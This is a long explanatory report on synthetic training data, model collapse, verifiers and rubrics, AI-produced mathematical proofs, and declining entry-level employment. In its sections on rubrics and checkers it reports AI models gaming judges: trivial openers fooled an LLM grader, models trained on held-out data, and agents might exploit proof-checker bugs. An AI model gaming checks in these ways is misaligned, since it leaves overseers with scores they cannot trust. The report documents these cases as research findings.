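If 30% of a model's answers are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, then 79% of the accepted answers are correct. If the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the share stays at 30%, because its decisions carry no information about which answers are right.

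*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that "verification is all you need" to keep improving models with synthetic data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reviews experiments in which a verified subset worked much better than unchecked synthetic data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset. But verification alone is not enough. A checker can only select from what the model produces, so it can't supply a correct diagnosis that the model never generates. Any kind of error the checker consistently misses also passes into the next generation, much like the fixed mismatch c² in the regression formula.

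Rare cases matter in medicine. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) examined models trained on generated medical data. Both mixing in real data and filtering by quality slowed the loss of variety. With real data limited to 25%, filtered synthetic images resembled real ones about as closely as unfiltered mixtures with more real data did.

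For programming, the checker can be a test that runs in seconds. For a letter to a tenant, it may be a lawyer or a model applying a lawyer's rubric. Research on model collapse therefore gives developers a reason to keep paying for expert judgement even when they no longer need experts to write the answers.

### How developers use a model's output

The term "synthetic data" covers practices with very different risks. One is blind reuse, which means training on AI text without checking it, often without knowing that AI wrote it. Most experiments on model collapse imitate blind reuse. In real training it happens mostly by accident, when a developer collects web pages that include AI text.

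Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. The smaller models improved because R1 could do things they could not. Distillation spreads existing ability cheaply, but it can't improve the strongest model, because there is no stronger model to train it on.

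A developer can also have a model rewrite human text. Moonshot AI tested this for *Kimi K2* (2025). A model that trained once on each of ten rewritten versions answered 28.9% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for a model that trained ten times on the original wording. Rewriting helps a model learn more from existing human text, but it doesn't replace new human text, because the facts still come from people.

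Filtered generation keeps only those of a model's attempts that pass a check, as in the programming example. The resulting data can be better than the model's average output, so this is the most promising of these practices for going beyond what existing models can do. Developers often combine several of the practices. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), synthetic text made up 40% of the data in Phi-4's main training run, and rewritten web text made up another 15%. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which had produced much of that text, on some science and mathematics tests. It did poorly on obscure facts, as small models usually do.

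### AI text on the web

Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written depend heavily on what counts as AI-written. Graphite, a search-marketing company, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. It estimated in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) that about half of new articles were AI-written from late 2024. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025 and found some AI text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. Both companies counted new pages, which are a small part of everything online, and the shares may have changed since.

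Developers can filter web pages with similar detectors. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) derives a formula for the effect, which has the same form as the one for a checker. Suppose half the collected text is human, and a detector keeps 90% of the human text but lets through 20% of the AI text. Filtering then raises the human share from 50% to 82%. If AI writing becomes harder to recognise and 60% of it gets through, the human share rises only to 60%. Detection alone is therefore likely to become a weaker defence as models improve. But developers who want useful text can also filter for quality, which doesn't require knowing who wrote each page.

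*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides indirect evidence that such curation has worked. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better models. The newer datasets came from broader collections of web pages and better filtering. These improvements outweighed any harm from AI text in the datasets, at least for small models answering fairly easy questions.

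### Whether training has suffered

Evidence about the largest models was scarce until November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The record covers models since GPT-3.5 and measures how well each predicts the next token in a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company held out for testing.

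Raschka (2026) explains the measure in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 100% gives a loss of zero. The published figure is the average loss over all tokens in the test. This average is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure that Shumailov and colleagues reported.

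Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the earlier period and about 17% a year in the later one.

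If AI text on the web were ruining pretraining in general, the loss should have levelled off or risen. It nearly did level off for a while. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Contamination could explain that pause, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because the loss then fell steeply while AI text was still accumulating online. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, gives the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once.

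The exact slope is less certain than the direction. OpenAI says that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that loss has also fallen for Anthropic's models, so the improvement is not unique to OpenAI.

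The record is much weaker evidence about the value of human data, because it does not separate the effects of human text, synthetic text, computing power and better algorithms. Loss might have fallen even faster with more new human writing, or just as fast without it. The test also consists of code, where programs can easily check synthetic examples, so success there is weak evidence about law or medicine.

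Model collapse first damages what a model has learned about rare subjects, and an average loss can also hide that damage. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerned a rare subject, and the loss on those tokens rose by one point, a severe deterioration. The average would rise by only 0.0001, too little to notice beside an annual fall of 0.156. To find the damage, a developer would need separate tests on subjects such as rare diseases or obscure areas of law, and people who know enough to write them.

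Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the stages of training in which developers use most expert data. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Most of that progress must have come from later training, which used both expert data and verifiable rewards, and how much each contributed can't be determined from pretraining loss.

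## How far AI can learn advanced skills without new expert data

Developers may need little new expert data when a program can score a model's answers. The program can replace a human grader and score thousands of answers in the time an expert needs for one. No such program exists for much professional work, so developers have models grade the answers, often with rubrics, and the results are less reliable.

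### Learning from a program's score

A developer can train a model on many thousands of mathematics problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. A program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed attempts less likely.

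DeepSeek developed a common version of the method, which compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has one of −0.58. Training reinforces an attempt more strongly the further its advantage is above zero. The model therefore learns from whichever of its own approaches worked, without anyone showing it how to solve the problem.

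If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This seriously limits learning on hard problems. When each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 16 attempts produce at least one success only about 15% of the time, and when the chance is 0.1%, only 1.6% of the time. Expert demonstrations are most valuable for problems like these because they show the model an approach it would almost never find alone. Developers can also start with easier problems or run more attempts.

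People gave AlphaZero only the rules of the game and a learning method. It played against itself, so it always had an opponent of the right strength. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search through possible continuations improved on those suggestions. Google DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the result of the game. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

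DeepSeek brought the approach to language models in January 2025 with R1-Zero. The company took a model that had completed only pretraining and rewarded it for correct final answers, code that passed tests, and use of a fixed answer format. Its success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition for strong school students rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. The model also began to write much longer reasoning and recheck its steps. But the reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added thousands of readable demonstrations when it trained the finished R1 model. Even R1-Zero had learned from human text in pretraining and practised on problems with known answers.

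In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) doubted that reinforcement learning taught models anything new. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models solved more when the researchers allowed many attempts, often hundreds. Training seemed to make models better at reaching solutions they could already produce occasionally. If that were always true, any skill beyond a model's existing range would still have to come from people.

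### Tasks and grades from models

R1-Zero needed a supply of problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removed that need for one kind of task by having a single model write programming puzzles and then solve them. In one kind of puzzle, for example, the model had to predict what a short program would print, and the computer ran the program to find out. The model earned a reward for writing puzzles of useful difficulty:

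reward for a puzzle = 1 − share of attempts that solve it

One method trains a model on puzzles it writes itself. The model receives a reward of 0.875 for writing a puzzle that is solved in one of eight attempts, and no reward for one that is solved in every attempt or in none. The resulting model did slightly better on mathematics and programming tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. However, the method works only for puzzles that a computer can run, and it gives the model no information about which skills an employer would want.

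A model can score answers that no program can. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers wrote a short list of principles and had a model judge which of two answers followed them better. In *RLAIF*, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared this kind of feedback with human feedback for summarising text. Human raters preferred the summaries of the model trained on AI feedback to those of a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries in 71% of comparisons. For the model trained on human feedback, the figure was 73%. AI feedback can therefore replace a great deal of routine rating, though the judging model had learned from people what a good summary looks like.

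Rubrics let developers extend this to harder subjects. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues had a model write criteria for medical and scientific questions from reference answers, then trained a small model on the resulting scores. It did up to about 30% better on HealthBench, the collection of physicians' rubrics, than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating. Criteria that a model wrote without reference answers worked less well, so experts' work was still useful, though they now supplied the reference answers instead of the criteria.

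Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 compares its own open-ended answers against a rubric. Moonshot also kept training the model's judging on tasks with verifiable rewards, so that accuracy on those tasks might carry over to open-ended ones.

### Advanced mathematics in 2026

Al-Dahle expects advanced mathematics to lose its capacity for new insight once employers no longer need mathematicians. In 2026, AI systems produced new insights in the field at a rate few people had expected. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

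The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day on the grounds that its formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these checkers took less than 28 minutes.

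Programs can confirm that the code proves its statement, but people have to decide whether the statement is the right one. Specialists in Lean and number theory had already vetted this statement for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Vetting a statement is far less work than grading proofs, because specialists do it once per theorem rather than for every attempt.

People also have to make sure the checkers work. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including bugs in the programs that check Lean proofs. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless asked to, but he built a new checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The community soon used it on the Riemann proof.

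OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is that waves may focus very sharply but only for a short time. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The key was a new auxiliary equation, and OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof one day after the original, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.

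At the same time, OpenAI announced a physics result on the mathematical existence of the theory that describes the force binding atomic nuclei. It had no Lean proof of this result, and a group of experts that includes a Nobel laureate is reviewing it. Mathematics was in the same position as recently as February, when OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described the correctness of research-level proofs as "hard to establish without expert review". By September, one of the company's models could translate such a proof into Lean and verify it in 17 hours.

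The mathematicians' contribution varied. In August, while trying unsuccessfully to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a related result, which two mathematicians at Anthropic, including Alpöge, examined. For the full proof, Alpöge combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks and relied partly on mathematics that Alpöge says he has not mastered.

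OpenAI's staff gave less specialised guidance in September, when their system solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents. When the agents unexpectedly solved a related problem, the staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The staff needed judgement to decide where to use computing power, but less knowledge of fluid equations than a specialist would have needed to find the proof.

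These results contradict Al-Dahle's prediction that new insights would stop coming without mathematicians in ordinary jobs. They are also strong evidence against the claim that models can only repeat what human text already contains. But the models had learned from centuries of mathematical writing, and Alpöge's guidance drew on years of preparation for this one problem, so the results don't show that human data were unnecessary.

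Human understanding has fallen behind AI proofs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, used three AI systems to draft a readable guide to the Riemann proof. Two days after the release, the 265-page draft still relied on 13 assumptions that it did not prove, although the Lean version does prove the theorem. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote of an earlier AI proof that people still play "a vital role in discussing, digesting, and improving this proof".

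Al-Dahle distinguishes automating a field from understanding it, and his worry about mathematics still holds, but only for understanding. A shortage of mathematicians would now do more harm to people's understanding of new theorems than to the supply of them.

### When the answer comes late or the rules change

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Lawsuits, diagnoses and company strategies also have outcomes, but those outcomes are much harder to score.

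Reinforcement learning compares many attempts at the same task, but a lawyer can bring a particular lawsuit only once, and nobody finds out how another strategy would have done. Luck also makes the effect of skill hard to measure. If one strategy wins 55% of cases and another wins 50%, a developer would need the outcomes of about 1,560 comparable cases for each strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Cases take months or years, and the courts may have changed their approach before the last one ends.

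Developers can use old records to get verifiable rewards without waiting for new outcomes. They can hide the outcome of a closed case, or the later course of a patient's illness, and score the model on predicting it. This suits diagnosis better than treatment or legal strategy, because the record shows what happened after the choice someone made, but not what another choice would have led to. Records also have gaps. If no doctor ordered the test for a rare disease, the disease will not appear in the file, and training will penalise a model that correctly suspects it.

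Rule changes matter less than Al-Dahle suggests when the new rule is public. A model can look up a statute that parliament passed last month, so its developer doesn't have to retrain it for every amendment. But at first nobody knows how courts will apply the statute, and the earliest evidence comes from judges' published decisions. Lawyers and judges produce those decisions as part of their normal work. In such fields, a model depends on a working profession even if its developer buys no expert data.

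Business strategy combines the worst of these problems. A company enters a market once, the result takes years to appear, and competitors who learn from the move change the conditions for the next one. A simulation can score decisions quickly, but a model trained in it also learns the simulation's assumptions about competitors.

### Satisfying a rubric without being right

Rubrics can score all this work quickly, but the scores become less reliable when a model trains against them for long enough. If the rubric for the New Hampshire driveway case only awarded points, a model could learn to mention every defence it knew, because irrelevant ones would not lower its score. The rubric does penalise two irrelevant defences, but only because the expert who wrote it foresaw them. A model in training tries many thousands of answers and may find a flaw in the rubric that nobody foresaw.

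Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for true human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. Then they generated many answers to each request and picked the one that an imitation scored highest. With more answers to choose from, the imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. For this kind of selection, they found:

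gain in true quality = d × (α − β × d)

d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, α measures how useful the imitation is at first, and β measures how quickly its errors reduce the gain as d grows. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. If the developer picks the best of 22,000 instead, d is 3 and the gain falls to 0.75, even though the score is higher. The effect was weaker when the imitations were larger or had more of the stand-in's judgements to learn from.

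*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a cruder failure. One model was being trained to solve problems while a second model judged its answers against reference solutions. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", because the judge accepted these openings as correct. The researchers fixed the judge by training it to reject them. The fix was simple once somebody had looked at the answers, but anyone who saw only the scores would probably have thought training was going well.

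Moonshot AI acknowledges that the rubric it used for Kimi K2 may favour answers that sound confident even where the question is ambiguous. A physician might object that the evidence doesn't justify such an answer's tone. But a judging model that also favoured confidence would give it full marks, and so might a junior doctor who had learned from similar answers.

Rubrics therefore remain useful despite gaming, but a developer can train against one only for a limited time before an expert has to review and revise it. This takes far fewer hours than grading every answer would, but the expert must be able to recognise a bad answer that meets all the criteria.

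### From checkable tasks to judgement

Developers would need less of this supervision if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to uncheckable ones. Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same model on mathematics problems, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating worked solutions. Both methods improved its mathematics, but reinforcement learning largely kept or improved its other abilities, while imitation often damaged them. This is encouraging for training with verifiable rewards, though many of the tests outside mathematics also had definite answers, so they are limited evidence of transfer to uncheckable tasks.

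Results on tests of open-ended judgement are less encouraging. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added such tasks to METR's measurements in November. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on checkable tasks, however, continued at an exponential rate.

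Anthropic used a test called TASTE to see whether models share the judgement of experienced AI safety researchers. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals, the model has to pick the one that researchers preferred. At its highest effort, Anthropic's Fable 5 model made the same choice as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance.

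A comparison with published political science suggests that models learn some parts of judgement faster than others. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's study designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but the designs from almost all the leading models released since January 2026 did better than his. The graders still mostly rated the models' research questions as less valuable than Snyder's.

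The human graders disagreed about which questions were valuable. If experts generally disagree about this, more expert data would not solve the problem, because the model would be trained on contradictory judgments. The disagreement also makes it less certain that models lack a skill here, since there may be no common standard to measure them against.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, judged AI research proposals against later publications instead of using human graders. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did much worse on concrete approaches. One weakness of the comparison is that an excellent idea nobody happened to publish would count as a miss.

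### How close AI comes to professionals

Three tests compare AI with professionals on longer and more realistic work. They use different judges, which affects how much each test can show about the need for experts.

*GDPval*, OpenAI's test of office work by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, uses professionals as judges. The researchers recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. An average task takes an expert seven hours. On a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a human. Each comparison took more than an hour. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human on 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2 model that December, and current models are considerably stronger.

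These scores are weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because the test leaves out tasks that depend heavily on it. The test also gives the model complete instructions at the start, whereas a professional often has to find out what the client needs. Models scored worse when the researchers withheld some of the context. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated judge, which agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. The researchers still don't regard the judge as a full substitute for experts.

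The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects in fields including architecture, video and game design. The projects had taken the original freelancers a median of about 11 hours. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model. Much of the early progress may have come from removing faults that a client can see without expert help, such as a broken video file or a floor plan with no door.

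TasteVal tests a skill that researchers often regard as tacit. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose AI experiments and draw conclusions from them. The model under test never writes the code. It describes an experiment, a fixed AI agent carries it out and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. Each run has up to 40 hours on one graphics processor, and a program scores the final product. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and kept the best human attempt on each of the eight tasks. They then calculated:

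compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs for a given score ÷ time the model needs for the same score

The multiplier measures how many times faster a model reaches a given score than an expert does, so it is 2 if the expert takes 20 hours and the model takes 10. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. With only eight tasks, the true value could plausibly lie between 1.15 and 4.37. The leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, and that growth has not accelerated.

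The result counts against the idea that people can acquire this kind of judgement only through years of practice, and that models must therefore learn it from them. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and that a program can check, and they gave the models the problem to work on. Models did less well at deciding which problem deserves the effort in the political science comparison.

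Even though a program judged the work, people had to guard against cheating. An AI auditor looked for scores that models had obtained by breaking the rules, and the researchers confirmed each case by hand. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress. The auditor found no such violations in the leading models' final submissions, although an auditor of the same generation may miss subtler ones.

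### Training models and checking their work

Hospitals may need doctors to check a model's work long after its developer stops needing them to train it. Checking would also take many more people than training. If American lawyers spent a tenth of their time reviewing AI's work, that would equal 130,000 full-time jobs, compared with the 10,000 to 20,000 that all of Mercor's revenue could pay for. When a lawyer corrects an AI's draft contract, a developer could also train on the correction if the client allowed it.

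Reviewers need much of the same skill as the people who write rubrics, and they have to develop it somewhere. The table compares the need for both kinds of work across fields. The entries for people are rough judgements, and those for mathematics would have been quite different at the start of 2026.

| Field | Type of feedback | Speed of feedback | People needed for training | People needed to check or use results |
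|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | Win or loss under fixed rules | Minutes | None | None |
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Minutes to hours | Few, mainly to choose problems | Few, to vet statements, maintain checkers and explain proofs |
| Programming | Automated tests | Seconds to hours | Some, for hard tasks and good design | Reviewers who know what users need and what tests miss |
| AI experiments | Measured performance | Hours to days | Some, to design realistic tasks | Researchers who choose problems and look for cheating |
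| Diagnosis | Later test results, physicians' rubrics | Days to years | Specialists, especially for rare diseases | Doctors responsible for the patient |
| Law | Rubrics, court decisions | Months to years | Specialists in narrow or changing areas | Lawyers responsible for the advice, and judges |
| Business strategy | Profit, mixed with luck and competitors' moves | Years | Experienced managers, whose views may conflict | Managers who make the decision |
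| Choice of research questions | Researchers' opinions, later influence | Years | Researchers, who often disagree | Researchers and funders who decide what to pursue |

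## Whether AI is reducing entry-level jobs

Many of the people who could be checking AI's legal or medical work in 2040 are now looking for their first job. In the United States, employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in those occupations have kept their jobs. Payroll records document the fall well, but economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

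### Six facts from payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence, and an August 2026 update extends it to June of that year. The three Stanford economists use records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms that employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in each month from January 2021. The sample is large enough to study 23-year-old programmers separately from 43-year-old ones, which government surveys can rarely do reliably.

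AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI can do or speed up. The main measure comes from ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 rated whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for each task. Tasks that would need additional software to reach that saving counted half as much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use these ratings to sort occupations into five groups. Customer service representatives, software developers and accountants are in the most exposed fifth, and cleaners and construction labourers are in the least exposed.

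A second measure, from Anthropic, records what people ask its model Claude to do. It separates automation, where the user hands over a task, from complementary use, where the user works with the model to learn, check or improve something.

The first of the six facts is that the records show no widespread loss of jobs to AI. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

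The second is the gap for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If it had been 100 in both at the start, it would now be 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the rest:

gap = 1 − 89/110 = 19%

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so young people's employment in the exposed ones fell by less than 19%. Their employment across all occupations fell by only about 2%. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

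The gap has also widened steadily, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. It opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Workers leave this age group when they turn 26, so the group shrinks when firms stop replacing them.

The fifth fact from Brynjolfsson and colleagues is that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in the share of an occupation's AI use that automates work. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 50. AI use that complements workers had no such association with young people's employment. The sixth fact is that base pay has hardly diverged, although this measure excludes bonuses and stock.

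Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that beginners suffer most because they rely on codified knowledge, which models have also learned from texts. To test this, they had a language model score 7,514 job titles for how much each depends on codified and on tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in highly codified occupations, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in highly tacit ones. Both results fit Al-Dahle's account of what models can and cannot copy. But the result for codified knowledge loses statistical significance after accounting for how many workers in an occupation have degrees, so it is hard to tell whether AI is replacing textbook knowledge or graduates are struggling for other reasons.

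### How firm the gap is

Education is also the biggest problem for the main result. The table shows how much less employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The estimates come from a smaller set of firms whose records go back to 2018. A negative number in the last column would mean employment grew more in the exposed occupations.

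| Factors the estimate accounts for | Shortfall in growth, percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Accounting for education halves the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this adjustment could remove part of the effect they want to measure, because AI may affect jobs by replacing what graduates learned at university. But if something else has damaged the market for graduates, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. They treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

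Another difficulty is that employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, because office work fared better in the pandemic than restaurant or factory work. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic gain by about November 2022. The remaining 17 points took exposed occupations below their 2018–2019 position, so a return to normal can't explain them.

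The sample may also exaggerate the gap. ADP's clients are larger than typical firms, and the study includes only those that stayed with ADP throughout. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3%, about twice the national rate. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample over a similar period.

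The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations, although recent changes to the survey's population weights account for part of the difference. The fall therefore looks real in the kinds of offices where lawyers, accountants and programmers work, but doubtful in hospitals and schools.

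One result has weakened since the first version of the study. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations within the same firm, so that a firm's general troubles would not distort the result. They found that young people's employment had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. After they improved how they matched job titles to occupations and added newer data, the same method gives a drop of about 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated drop for the second most exposed fifth is still about 12%.

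Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* and say they cannot yet tell definitively whether AI is the cause. The study is strong evidence that young people's employment fell behind in exposed occupations at large American firms, but weaker evidence of what caused this.

### Rival explanations

Critics have blamed the decline on interest rates, overhiring by technology firms, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates make firms more cautious about hiring. An early start shows that something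 other than ChatGPT set off the decline, but it doesn't rule out that AI prolonged it.

Later evidence suggests interest rates are unlikely to be the main cause. The gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Occupations with high AI exposure also tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, since the most sensitive ones include construction jobs. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

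In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau study, Tucker (2026) tested the same explanation with government records that link workers to their employers. The study compared employment among workers aged 22 to 24 across industries within states. In the fifth of these industries most exposed to AI, young people's employment fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. Changes in monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative fall.

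Tucker's findings mostly support the Stanford study, and they don't depend on which firms use ADP. Hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because it is measured against a smaller workforce. A firm that replaces 40% of its young staff each year hires 40 people if it has 100 young workers and 35 if it has 88. The records don't list occupations, so a receptionist at a software company might count as more exposed than a programmer at a hospital. Tucker also found some signs that trends had shifted around the start of the pandemic.

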